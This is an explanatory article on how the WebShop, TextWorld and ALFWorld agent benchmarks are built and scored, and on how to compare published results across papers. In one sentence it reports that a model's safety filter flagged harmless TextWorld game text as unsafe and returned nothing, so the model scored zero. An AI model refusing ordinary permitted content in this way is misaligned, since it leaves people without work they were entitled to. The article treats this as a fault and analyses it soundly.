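The score levels are harder to compare than the order. Ma and colleagues think LASER did better on Amazon because Amazon has a stronger search engine, and Yao and colleagues explain the first-result rule's improvement the same way, but some of the improvement probably comes from the grading. People graded the Amazon purchases by hand, and hand grading alone raised the experts' WebShop score by 8.4 points. The first-result rule never selects an option, yet it scored 38.0 for options on Amazon, presumably because the graders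 gave credit for options already in the listing.

On eBay, people succeeded only 40% of the time. eBay doesn't allow some of the requested products, such as certain foods, and its search engine sometimes returned nothing for a long query. The highest score an agent could reach there is therefore probably well below the highest it could reach on WebShop.

The test also left out much of what makes real websites difficult. The script removed the layout, and the agents never had to log in, pay or deal with a pop-up. On Amazon, the agents took under 8 seconds per episode, while people took an average of 815 seconds.

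### What the requests leave out

WebShop's requests and rewards use only text, so a high score is no evidence that an agent can judge a product from its photo. Under the workers' guide, socks did not count as blue if only the picture showed the colour. Customer reviews don't affect the reward either. The team that developed the second version of the reward surveyed 75 people about what was missing from WebShop. Respondents said the most helpful additions would be reviews, similar products and answers to customers' questions.

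The wording of a request can also reveal the target product. Yao and colleagues point out that some attributes are very general, such as "easy to use", while some options are oddly specific, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". The search engine indexes option text, so an agent that searches for such a specific option may find the target without understanding the rest of the request.

A WebShop request also contains all the information the agent needs, which real shoppers rarely provide. Chen and colleagues built ChatShop to test agents on incomplete requests. They cut each request down to the product type and let the agent ask a simulated shopper up to five questions. The shopper was a language model that had been given the target product and answered in a few words.

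An agent built on GPT-4 earned an average reward of 80.1 out of 100 when it had the full request, and 48.8 when it had only the product type and could not ask questions. When it could choose to ask questions, it earned 49.7, which is no detectable improvement over 100 sessions. An agent built on GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower when it could ask questions (40.6) than when it could not (43.4). Both models are from 2023, and newer ones may well ask better questions, but their WebShop scores would not measure this.

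## How TextWorld games are generated, won and made harder

TextWorld generates games to each researcher's specification, so it has no fixed set of tasks. WebShop has one shop and one list of requests, so WebShop scores in different papers at least come from the same kind of task.

TextWorld's installation page gives an example of such a specification. The command `tw-make custom --world-size 5 --nb-objects 10 --quest-length 5` produces a game with five rooms, at least ten objects and a quest of five actions. A game with 20 rooms and a quest of 20 actions would be much harder, but a result on either could be published as "a TextWorld score", so readers can't interpret a score without knowing which games were used.

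### How the generator builds a game

According to Côté and colleagues, the generator first creates the map by a random walk, moving around a grid in random directions and adding rooms as it goes. The researcher sets the number of rooms, the size of the grid and whether there are doors between rooms. A small grid packs the rooms closely, which tends to create loops in the map.

Next, the generator distributes objects randomly across the rooms. Some, such as fridges and tables, are fixed in place. The player can carry others, which may start on the floor, in a container, on a surface or in the player's inventory.

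TextWorld represents the state of a game as a list of facts, for example that the player and the fridge are in the kitchen, the fridge is open and the apple is in the fridge. Each action is a rule that requires certain facts to be true and changes some of them. To take the apple from the fridge, the player must be in the same room as the fridge, and the fridge must be open with the apple inside. Taking it replaces the fact that the apple is in the fridge with the fact that it is in the inventory.

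A quest is a chain of actions in which each action produces a fact that the next one needs. Opening the fridge lets the player take the apple, and taking the apple lets the player eat it. The generator rejects circular chains, such as opening and then closing the same fridge.

The generator can build this chain forwards from a starting state or backwards from a chosen ending. Côté and colleagues illustrate the backward method with the quest "open fridge", "take apple from fridge", "eat apple":

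1. The generator places the player in a kitchen.
2. The last action is eating the apple, so the player must be holding one just before the end. The generator creates an apple and puts it in the inventory.
3. The player got the apple by taking it from a container, so the generator creates an open fridge and moves the apple into it.
4. The player opened the fridge, so it must have been closed before that. The generator closes it, and this becomes the starting state of the game.

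The player starts in a kitchen with a closed fridge and performs the three actions in the normal order. Generating long quests backwards takes much less computation, because the forward method has to generate every possible sequence of actions and then look for those with the right ending.

Finally, the generator turns the facts into text with a grammar, which is a set of templates with gaps for nouns and adjectives. The nouns "box" and "cup" and the adjectives "dusty" and "red" give four possible object names. Some adjectives are clues, such as when a red key opens the red chest. The researcher can also choose a plain theme that strips names of their ordinary meaning. In one example from the paper, a tiny grape becomes "adj9 snack3" and a dusty bench becomes "adj44 stand0". This theme was meant to make the language easier for small networks to learn, but it may well make the game harder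 for a large language model, because knowledge of what people do with grapes and benches no longer helps.

### What counts as winning

The generator uses the facts that the quest's last action produces as the winning condition, so the player wins the apple game once the apple has been eaten. Any state in which all these facts are true counts as a win, whichever route the player took. The agent in the bedroom episode could therefore waste a turn examining the door and still win.

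An agent succeeds if it reaches a winning state within the step limit. TextWorld checks this against its own list of facts, without interpreting descriptions, so it avoids WebShop's problem with products that fit the request but are described in different words.

Some games also award points for subgoals, so an agent can earn points without winning. The cooking games give one point for each necessary ingredient that the player acquires or prepares correctly, and another for completing the recipe. The maximum differs from game to game, so *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019) reports the percentage of available points. The easiest of the ten cooking games in *TALES* (2025) has a maximum of 3. An agent that earned two points in that game and then ran out of steps would have 67% of the points and a success rate of zero.

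In games written for people, points can be an even weaker measure of how well an agent plays. Côté and colleagues tried three simple agents on 50 such games, and all three scored 36 points on *Advent*, which is the score the player starts with.

TextWorld can provide a different kind of partial reward during training. It tracks a sequence of commands that would win the game from the current state. The reward is positive if the agent's last action shortened that sequence and negative if it lengthened it. These rewards indicate whether the agent is getting closer to the goal, but their total is not a success rate either.

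### Why every generated game can be won

The generator checks at each stage that the player can reach the goal from the starting state. In the apple example, the player can do so because the generator found the starting state by undoing the winning actions one at a time. No TextWorld game is therefore faulty in the way a WebShop request can be, and an agent can score 100% if it has enough steps and information to find the solution.

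Failures are also easier to interpret on TextWorld than on WebShop. If a TextWorld agent had ample time and clear instructions but still failed, the cause was almost certainly the agent's own mistake or a fault in the program that connects it to the game. *BALROG* (2024) reports such a fault: Google's Gemini models scored 0% on TextWorld because their interface kept flagging the harmless game text as unsafe and returning nothing.

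The guarantee covers only the starting state, and an agent can still make a game unwinnable. In the game with the tiny grape, the agent could eat the grape instead of putting it on the bench. None of the rules that Côté and colleagues list can restore eaten food, so the agent could keep issuing valid commands until the step limit with no chance of winning.

The step limit should also exceed the number of commands a quest requires, so that an agent can take some unnecessary actions and still win. Li and colleagues allowed 50 actions for the nine-command bedroom quest.

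### The settings that change the difficulty

Researchers can adjust a TextWorld game in several ways, listed in TextWorld's *tw-make* documentation and in the original paper. These are the main ones.

| Setting | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | One room, or a few | Many rooms, with dead ends |
| Quest length | One action | Twenty actions or more |
| Doors and containers | None, or already open | Closed, or locked with a key elsewhere |
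| Objects | Only those the quest needs | Many that have nothing to do with the quest |
| Instructions | Every action, in order | Only the last action, or nothing |
| Admissible commands | Shown to the agent | Withheld |

The first four settings change the game itself, while the last two change only what the agent is told, which can matter at least as much. In the bedroom episode, the instructions gave every step. If they had described only the last action, the agent would have known to put the milk on the stove, but would have had to find the key and then search the house for the milk. With no instructions, it would have had no reason to connect the milk with the stove, and could have won only by trial and error.

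With a list of admissible commands, the agent chooses a command instead of composing one. Most word combinations a player could type mean nothing. Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters (2023), in *Challenges for Automated Affordance Extraction via External Knowledge Database*, put the number of possible commands in *Zork* at about 200 billion. The agent in the bedroom chose from eight commands. Six of these only examine something, look around or check the inventory. The other two open the trunk and the chest of drawers, and the instructions had already told the agent to open the trunk.

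These settings probably explain much of why that game was easy. It closely resembles one described in TextWorld's *A Simple Game* documentation, in which the player must find the right food in a house and cook it. The house has a fixed map, with a bedroom beside the kitchen and a living room next to it, as in the episode. The researcher chooses whether the goal is "detailed", "brief" or absent. Li and colleagues, who generated 2,500 games for training and 200 for testing, seem to have used the detailed version. If so, their test games all take place in the same house and give the agent the steps of the solution in order.

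TextWorld can also show the agent the full current state or a complete list of commands that wins the game. A paper reporting a score should therefore state what the agent saw as well as which games it played.

### The thirty levels of Treasure Hunter

In Treasure Hunter, the generator puts the player and two objects in a random maze, and the opening message names the object to find. The player wins by picking up that object and loses by picking up the other. Côté and colleagues defined 30 levels in three bands.

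| Levels | Rooms | Quest length | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1 to 5 actions | None; the rooms are empty apart from the two objects |
| 11–20 | 10 | 2 to 10 actions | Closed doors and containers |
| 21–30 | 20 | 3 to 20 actions | Locked doors and containers |

Quest length resets to near the bottom of its range at the start of each band, so a higher level is not always harder in every respect. A level 20 game takes ten actions and a level 21 game only three, although level 21 has twice as many rooms and some of its locks need keys.

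In 2018 the team tested three agents on 100 new games at each of nine levels. An agent scored +1 for picking up the right object, −1 for the wrong one, and 0 if it had picked up neither after 1,000 steps.

Two of the agents came from earlier research on text adventures and composed their own commands. The BYU agent used word statistics to guess which verbs go with which objects. The Golovin agent picked out important words in a room's description and looked for matching commands in a collection taken from game solutions, tutorials and source code. The third agent chose at random from the admissible commands. The table gives the average scores.

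| Level | Random | BYU | Golovin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −0.16 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 10 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The designed agents did better on the simplest games, but the random agent beat both at every tested level from 11 upwards. It had a large advantage because it tried only commands that the game would accept. It finished those games in 44 to 108 steps on average. The designed agents averaged between 830 and 998 steps, so in most games they must have used all or nearly all of their 1,000 steps without picking up either object.

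Côté and colleagues note that the random agent is not directly comparable with the other two, and that typing at random would do badly because most of the commands would make no sense. They included the random agent to give a rough idea of how hard each level was. Language-model scores require the same caution, because if one team gives its agent a list of admissible commands and another does not, the difference between their scores may come mostly from the list.

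The random agent's scores are also oddly high. Because it ignored the opening message, we might expect it to pick up the wrong object as often as the right one and average about zero. At level 21 it scored 0.39, which corresponds to about 70 right objects in 100 games if it always picked one up. The paper doesn't explain why, but perhaps the generator tends to put the wrong object somewhere harder to reach. Evidently an agent can score well above zero on these levels without knowing which object it is looking for. Anyone who uses Treasure Hunter should also report a random agent's score on the same games, so that readers can see how much of another agent's score required no understanding.

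### Coin Collector and the cooking games

Coin Collector is the simplest of the common TextWorld games. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to test exploration. The rooms form a chain, with the player at one end and a coin at the other, and the only commands are the four compass directions and "take coin". The easy mode has no side rooms. In the medium mode, each room on the path has one dead end attached, and in the hard mode it has two. The level is the number of actions on the shortest path. Yuan and colleagues used levels up to 30, and the current generator supports levels up to 300.

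Even Coin Collector's hard mode has a simple solution. One of the team's trained agents played almost perfectly on new hard games, and the team found from its commands that it always tried a room's exits in anticlockwise order and turned back at dead ends. Such an agent needs to remember only its previous command. The method works on every game of this type because the maps have no loops. So a perfect score, even at a high level, is weak evidence that an agent can remember where it has been.

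Whether this method is good enough depends on the step limit. In hard mode, the agent might have to check two dead ends in every room, at two moves each, before taking the right exit. That makes five moves per room, or about 150 on a level 30 game, and Yuan and colleagues allowed 200. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) allowed only 25 steps for a maze of 40 rooms with a shortest path of 20, which leaves five spare moves, enough for two wrong turns. About half the rooms must be off the path. If each room on the path has one dead end and nothing shows which exit is right, a player who guesses will take around ten wrong turns. An agent that doesn't know the map could then win only with extraordinary luck, so the highest success rate it could reach would be far below 100%.

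Agents that always find the coin have the same success rate but can differ in how many moves they take. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) compared three learning methods on hard games with a shortest path of 30 steps. The methods' routes averaged 30, 38 and 42 steps.

The cooking games are more varied. Microsoft created them for First TextWorld Problems, a competition that ran from December 2018 to May 2019. The player has to find the kitchen, read the recipe in a cookbook, collect the ingredients, cut or cook them as the recipe requires, prepare the meal and eat it. According to Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems* (2018), the ingredients, their locations and the layout of the house change between games so that an agent can't memorise one procedure.

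The competition supplied 4,440 games of 222 types, each type defined by a combination of skills. In one type, the player has to find all three ingredients of a recipe in a nine-room house where some doors or containers are closed, and can carry only a limited number of items. The documentation for TextWorld's *The Cooking Game* lists a separate setting for each of these features, and for cutting and cooking. Researchers can also reserve certain foods, and certain ways of preparing familiar foods, for the test games, so an agent trained on the other games has to follow a recipe it has not seen before.

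Some papers run the cooking games on a different program. *TextWorldExpress* (2022) describes a rewritten version of several TextWorld games that runs about a thousand times faster, according to *TALES*, but requires more exact wording of commands. An agent that types its own commands could therefore score lower on this version than on the original, even though the games look the same.

### ALFWorld is a different benchmark

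ALFWorld is easy to confuse with TextWorld because it runs on TextWorld's engine. For *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a text game to match each household scene they took from ALFRED, a benchmark for simulated robots. An agent could then learn a task in text and attempt it in the visual simulation.

The tasks come in six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a lamp. There are 3,553 tasks for training, 140 for testing in familiar rooms and 134 for testing in new ones. The agent receives a goal, such as "put a pan on the dining table", but not the steps to reach it, and often has to search drawers and cabinets for the object.

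The confusion between ALFWorld and TextWorld starts in the ALFWorld paper, where a results table labels the text version of ALFWorld "TextWorld". In that column, the best agents succeeded on 40% of all tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones. Comparing these figures with scores on TextWorld games such as Treasure Hunter or the cooking games would mean comparing unrelated tasks. Scores on the two benchmarks still differ widely for recent models. Li and colleagues' GPT-4o agent succeeded on 58% of ALFWorld tasks but nearly 99% of TextWorld games.

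### Which skills the games test

TextWorld games can test whether an agent explores efficiently, without returning to rooms it has finished with. They can also test whether it remembers facts that are no longer on the screen, such as the location of a blue key it saw before finding a blue chest, and whether it can work out which actions are possible with which objects.

How much a TextWorld game tests an agent's skills depends on its settings. Step-by-step instructions remove most of the need to explore, and a list of admissible commands removes most of the need to work out what is possible. The program also gives the language model the full record of the episode at every step, which makes remembering easier. With all three kinds of help, the agent mainly has to match the next instruction to a command on the list. Gelhausen and colleagues observe that people often find the solutions to TextWorld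 games very easy or even obvious, so it is not surprising that strong language models also solve them easily.

Even the hard settings produce simple quests, which Côté and colleagues list as a limitation because each action depends only on the one before it. Quests in adventure games written for people often have several branches that come together later. For example, a player might need a lamp from the attic and a rope from the shed before going down a well, and could fetch them in either order. The current generator can create quests with several subquests, or several quests in parallel, and a cooking recipe with three ingredients has some of this structure. Researchers who want to test planning should check that their chosen games use these options, since the default is a single quest.

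Games from the original generator also had no characters other than the player and no events that happened without the player's action, such as a door locking after ten turns. Actions always had the same result in the same situation. A high score on games like these is therefore no evidence that an agent can deal with other people, meet a deadline within the game or recover when a sensible action fails by chance.

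## Reading published scores: where models stand and why papers disagree

The same model's WebShop success rate can differ by ten percentage points when a different team tests it, so it helps to start with one team's results for several models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing models on both benchmarks without further training and capped each episode at 50 actions. The table gives the success rates in the real environments. The last column, calculated from the WebShop percentages, shows which task counts would produce them.

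| Agent | TextWorld | WebShop | Counts that fit the WebShop figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.44% | 5.99% | 10 of 167 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 17.73% | 25 of 141 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 21.14% | 26 of 123, or 37 of 175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 25.00% | 50 of 200, among others |
| GPT-4o | 98.84% | 29.36% | 32 of 109 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 51.00% | 102 of 200, or 51 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61.00% | 122 of 200, or 61 of 100 |

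On TextWorld, five of the seven agents won every game, and all seven scored within 2.6 percentage points of each other. On WebShop, their scores span 55 points. GPT-4o-mini won 97% of its TextWorld games but completed only 6% of its WebShop requests. That is less than the 9.6% achieved on the original test requests by always buying the first search result.

The newest models in the table are GPT-5 (August 2025 version) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). AI companies have released stronger models since then, so 61% is roughly what a good prompted agent scored in late 2025, and prompted agents today may score higher.

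### Not every agent seems to have attempted 200 tasks

Li and colleagues list 200 test tasks for each benchmark, so each task is worth half a point and every success rate should end in .0 or .5. Six of the 14 rates in the table do not. For example, the only result from 200 or fewer tasks that matches GPT-4o's 29.36% on WebShop is 32 successes in 109. On TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini's 97.44% fits 190 wins in 195 games, and GPT-4o's 98.84% fits 171 in 173. The 2.6-point spread on TextWorld may therefore reflect only five lost games.

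Claude's WebShop rate could come from 100 or 200 tasks, but 100 seems more likely. Li and colleagues give nine WebShop results for Claude under various conditions, and all are whole percentages. With 200 tasks, about half should have ended in .5.

The missing episodes may have crashed, or the model provider's service may have failed partway through. The effect on the scores depends on whether the missing tasks were typical. Long, wandering episodes have more chances to crash and are probably also more likely to fail, so leaving them out would probably inflate an agent's score.

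The missing tasks could lower GPT-4o's score the most. Its success rate would be 16% if it had failed all 91 of them and 61.5% if it had solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate correction could change the order of the weaker agents. Counting every missing task as a failure would put GPT-4.1 at either 13% or 18.5%, so it might overtake GPT-4o. The large leads of GPT-5 and Claude are much more certain than the order of the models below them.

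### Small models still lose at TextWorld

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 again, along with several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The number in each Qwen3 name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Every percentage is consistent with a test set of 200 tasks.

| Agent | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 16.5% |
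| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 39% |

These TextWorld games can still separate agents if the agents are weak enough. Qwen3-1.7B won only 3.5% of the games and ran out of steps in the other 96.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model ran out of steps in 25.5% of its games, and the 14-billion-parameter model in 1.5%. If running out of steps was almost the only way to lose, as it was for the 1.7B model, the 4B model won about three-quarters of its games and the 14B model won nearly all of them. Most of the improvement therefore happens between roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters, so a team training models of that size could learn a good deal from these games.

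WebShop separates weaker models less clearly than TextWorld does. Qwen3-8B leads Qwen3-0.6B by 87 points on TextWorld but by only 8 points, or 16 tasks, on WebShop. GPT-4o and GPT-5, however, differ by half a point on TextWorld and 20 points on WebShop. Researchers should therefore choose between the benchmarks based on which agents they want to compare.

The small models also show that comparisons across papers can be misleading. Qwen3-0.6B's 6.5% on WebShop is slightly higher than the 5.99% that Li and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini, yet GPT-4o-mini won nearly all its TextWorld games and Qwen3-0.6B won none. The close WebShop scores are not good evidence that the two models shop equally well, because the two teams may have run slightly different tests.

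### Which TextWorld games these were

Both teams seem to have used short quests of the same type. The sample game from Huang and colleagues takes eight commands: the agent opens an antique trunk, takes a key, unlocks a door, opens it, goes east to the kitchen, opens the refrigerator, takes a lettuce and puts it on the stove. The agent sees a list of available actions at every turn. The game from Li and colleagues described earlier has the same first five commands and ends with milk on the stove.

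The origin of the TextWorld games is less clear. Huang and colleagues say their tasks for both benchmarks come from AgentGym, a public collection of environments for language-model agents. Li and colleagues also took their WebShop tasks from AgentGym, but generated their own TextWorld games with the official software. Huang and colleagues built on the earlier team's data and models, so they probably reused those games or generated very similar ones.

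All the TextWorld scores in the two tables above therefore come from easy games, and they are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do on a 20-room treasure hunt with no list of commands. The teams' GPT-4o scores are close (98.84% and 99.5%), but they aren't strong evidence that the setups matched, because an agent this near the ceiling would score about the same under many setups.

### Why GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored about ten points lower in the later paper

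On WebShop, GPT-4o scored 29.4% in the first team's tests and 19% in the second's, and GPT-5 scored 51% and 39%. Both teams used the same dated versions of the models, the same WebShop prompt and the same 50-step limit, and each drew 200 test tasks from AgentGym. Several other differences between their tests could explain the second team's lower scores.

The missing tasks might be enough to explain the difference between GPT-4o's two scores. Its success rate in the earlier paper could have been as low as 16% over all 200 tasks, so the later result of 19% is within the possible range. This explanation is weaker for GPT-5 because its 51% in the earlier paper probably covers all 200 tasks. It solved about 102 tasks in that paper and 78 in the later one, and a difference of 24 is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

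One known difference is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely word each time. Li and colleagues report a temperature of 1.0 for collecting their training episodes and may have used it for testing too. An agent at temperature 0 may be more likely to repeat a failed search, while some randomness could help it try different words. Without a direct test, we can't tell whether this explains a ten-point difference.

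The shop could also have differed in its randomly drawn price limits or in the number of products loaded. Neither team's description of its environment gives the number of products.

The program around the model is another possible cause. The larger Qwen3 models often stopped before buying anything, which could happen if the program ends an episode when it can't find a valid action in the model's reply. If so, asking the model to try again would prevent some of those early stops. But GPT-5 may have failed for other reasons.

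The papers don't settle which explanation is right, but GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o is similar in both, at 21.6 points in the first and 20 in the second. Each team's setup seems to have raised or lowered both models' scores by similar amounts, so the lead within each paper is more trustworthy than either model's score. A ten-point difference between two models from different papers could come entirely from the setup.

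### Agents trained on WebShop

Small models can score far higher than any of these prompted agents if they are first trained on WebShop. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning. Training starts a few actions before the end of a successful shopping trip and moves back towards the opening search page as the agent improves. Later, it also starts from situations the agent has reached by itself.

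*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing et al., 2026) applies a different method, EFCA, to the same models. EFCA gives more weight to actions that the environment's response suggests were useful, and less to stretches in which the agent makes no progress. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang et al., 2026) identifies steps at which the model's confidence is unusually high or low compared with other visits to the same page. At those steps, it rewards the model for taking the request and its earlier actions into account.

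| Trained agent | Base model | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 92.5 | 82.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.6 | 80.2% |
| Huo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 78.9% |
| Huo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.8 | 75.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 85.9 | 69.0% |

A fourth team, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), reached 76.8% with Qwen3-8B in *From History to State*. A rule-based program tracks the episode and shows their agent which product it has inspected, which options it has selected and which remain. Forgetting to select options is one of the main ways agents lose reward on WebShop, so part of this score is due to the tracker.

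Without training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeds on 7.8% of requests with a plain prompt, according to Du and colleagues' baseline table. Their best result is about 75 points higher. It leaves little room for improvement, since its success rate is roughly five points below the choice oracle's 87.8% and its task score is three points below the oracle's.

The shrinking gap between model sizes also suggests a nearby ceiling. With PPO, an older training method, the 7B model's success rate is 17.2 points higher than the 1.5B model's (68.7% to 51.5%). The gap is 7.8 points with GiGPO, a stronger method, and 2.4 points with the method from Du and colleagues. A ceiling would narrow the gap, but so would a training method that helps small models most, so this is supporting evidence at best.

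WebShop may thus be close to saturation for agents trained on it, even though prompted agents still have plenty of room to improve. This assumes that the trained agents were tested on something like the original benchmark. Du and colleagues and Huo and colleagues both describe WebShop as having more than 1.1 million products, but they may have loaded a smaller copy. If they used the 1,000-product version, the oracle's 87.8% would be the wrong comparison, and 82.6% could be further from the maximum.

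### One measurement, printed several times

The papers on trained agents also report scores for off-the-shelf models. Du et al., Huo et al. and Qi et al. all give GPT-4o a success rate of 23.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.9%. These figures match because they come from earlier work, so they are not three independent measurements. Du et al. credit their baselines to the papers that introduced two other training methods, GiGPO and CRPS, and Huo et al. credit the GPT-4o figure to the paper on a third, GraphGPO.

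Du and colleagues stop their agents after 15 steps on WebShop, and Huo and colleagues after 30. A single GPT-4o result can't match both limits, so at least one of the tables compares agents with different step limits. The tables are also weak evidence that a small trained model beats the best general ones, because the general models they include are old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 61% in late 2025.

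Copying published scores matters more when a paper claims to improve on another training method. The two papers below report different success rates for the same methods applied to the same models. GRPO, a widely used method, trains a model on several attempts at each task and rewards the attempts that beat the group's average. GiGPO adds comparisons between individual steps.

| Method and model | In Du and colleagues | In Huo and colleagues |
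|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8% | 78.4% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8% | 71.4% |
| GiGPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.0% | 73.8% |

The GRPO result for the smaller model differs by 14.6 points between the two tables, which is more than most new methods gain over the best earlier one. On the 7B model, GRPO is better than PPO in one table but not in the other. Presumably someone reran GRPO and GiGPO under better conditions but kept the old PPO result, and later papers copied this mix of old and new results.

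The size of a reported advance also depends on which earlier results a team chooses to include. Du and colleagues report an 8.6-point lead over CRPS, the strongest earlier method in their table for the 7B model. That table does not include GraphGPO, which Huo and colleagues list at 80.3%. Including that score would shrink the lead to 2.3 points, although this comparison across papers is shaky too.

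Copied rows can also contain mistakes. For HGPO, another training method, the table from Huo and colleagues gives identical results for the 1.5B and 7B models, to the second decimal, on both WebShop and ALFWorld. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other.

Comparisons run entirely by one team avoid these problems. Du and colleagues, for instance, trained the 1.5B model with parts of their method removed. The model scored 68.8% when it practised only backwards from the end, and 80.2% with the full method. That 11.4-point gap is better evidence for the method than its lead over scores from other papers.

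### What to check before comparing two scores

Anyone comparing two published scores can check the following points. If the papers differ on one, the comparison may still be useful, but only if the gap between the scores is much larger than the mismatch could cause.

- **Metric.** Make sure that both numbers are success rates or both are task scores. In the copied results, GPT-4o has a task score of only 31.8, well below the 45.6 of the rule that buys the first search result, although its success rate is more than twice as high. GPT-4o probably ended many episodes without buying anything, while the rule always buys something and collects partial credit. Authors can misread the metrics too. EFCA has a higher task score than GraphGPO but a lower success rate, and Huo and colleagues suggest that GraphGPO may simply be better at completing purchases. But success on WebShop takes more than completing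 a purchase.

- **Tasks.** Find out which requests the agents attempted and how many. The original test set has 500, Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues drew 200 from AgentGym, and Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, used 1,502. It takes a minute to check whether the percentages fit the stated number. Scores can shift within one paper as well: Luo and colleagues give Qwen2.5-32B an average reward of 0.293 in their main comparison but 0.358 as the starting point for a later experiment, perhaps because the tasks differed. For TextWorld, look for the type of game, the length of the quest and whether the agent had instructions and a list of commands.

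- **Catalogue size.** Look for the number of products actually loaded, since a general description of WebShop doesn't answer the question. If the paper doesn't give it, the settings in the released code may.

- **Step limit.** WebShop papers use 15, 30 and 50 steps. If a request needs two options, an agent with 15 steps can open and reject about five products before it has to buy, while one with 50 steps can reject about 22. More steps don't always help, though. Luo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B earned less than Qwen2.5-7B (0.293 against 0.509) because it often browsed until the limit without buying. Raising the limit from 15 to 30 steps did not close the gap.

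- **Prompt and surrounding program.** Qwen2.5-7B has a task score of 26.4 with a plain prompt in the copied tables, and 46.2 when it writes down its reasoning in the ReAct style. Luo and colleagues got 50.9 from the same model with their own prompt, which includes the earlier actions and the list of available ones. So the score nearly doubled with no change to the model. Check what the agent remembers, too. The trained agents from Huo and colleagues see only their two most recent steps, while a ReAct agent usually sees the whole episode.

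- **Training.** Compare prompted agents with prompted agents, and trained with trained. A trained agent's lead over a prompted one shows that the practice worked, and is weak evidence that the trained agent would do better in another shop.

- **Source of the baselines.** Trace every baseline to the team that measured it, which usually means reading the table's caption. A team that says it used the same settings for all methods may be describing only the runs that it did itself. If two papers copied a number from the same place, count it once.

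- **Meaning of the spread.** A figure such as 82.6% ± 1.2 looks like a measure of how reliable a training method is. Here, Du and colleagues trained one agent and tested it three times with different random seeds, so the 1.2 covers only luck during testing. Xie and colleagues also varied only the seeds used at test time. Training again from scratch could give a noticeably different agent, as it did in the original WebShop experiments. For a claim that one method trains better agents than another, the spread between training runs is the one that counts.

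## How small a difference can be detected near the ceiling

Agents with scores near the ceiling are hard to compare for three reasons. The gap between their scores may be due to chance. A real gain in ability may raise the score too little for the test to detect. And a few faulty tasks may affect the scores as much as the agents' abilities do. A larger test reduces the first two problems, but not the third if the same share of its tasks is faulty.

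### What 200 wins in 200 games shows

GPT-5 won all 200 of its TextWorld games in the tests by Huang and colleagues, but it might not win every game of the same kind. An agent that wins 99% of such games in the long run has a 13% chance of winning 200 in a row. For an agent that wins 98%, the chance is about 2%.

A confidence interval turns this reasoning into a range. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate. The usual formula, based on the normal distribution, is

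s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the success rate as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For GPT-5's 39% on WebShop, it gives a reasonable 32% to 46%. For a score of 100%, 1 − s is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 200 games had removed all doubt. For GPT-4o's 99.5%, it runs from 98.5% to 100.5%, which is impossible.

The formula goes wrong because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed score, and a sample without failures appears to have no variation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that fits the observed score, given how much scores would vary at that rate. For a perfect score, the lower end is n / (n + 3.84), so 200 wins out of 200 give an interval of 98.1% to 100%. For GPT-4o's 199 wins, the interval is 97.2%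 to 99.9%.

In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(200, 200).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` calculates the 95% Wilson interval for 200 successes in 200 trials. The usual formula is also unreliable below perfect scores. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions and true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

These intervals describe how the agent would do on other games of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US government's standards institute, calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the tasks in the test. There is little doubt that GPT-5 can win the 200 games in this test, because it has already won them.

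The intervals also assume that each game provides new information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how similarity between test items affects the variation in scores, using school maths problems generated from templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each.

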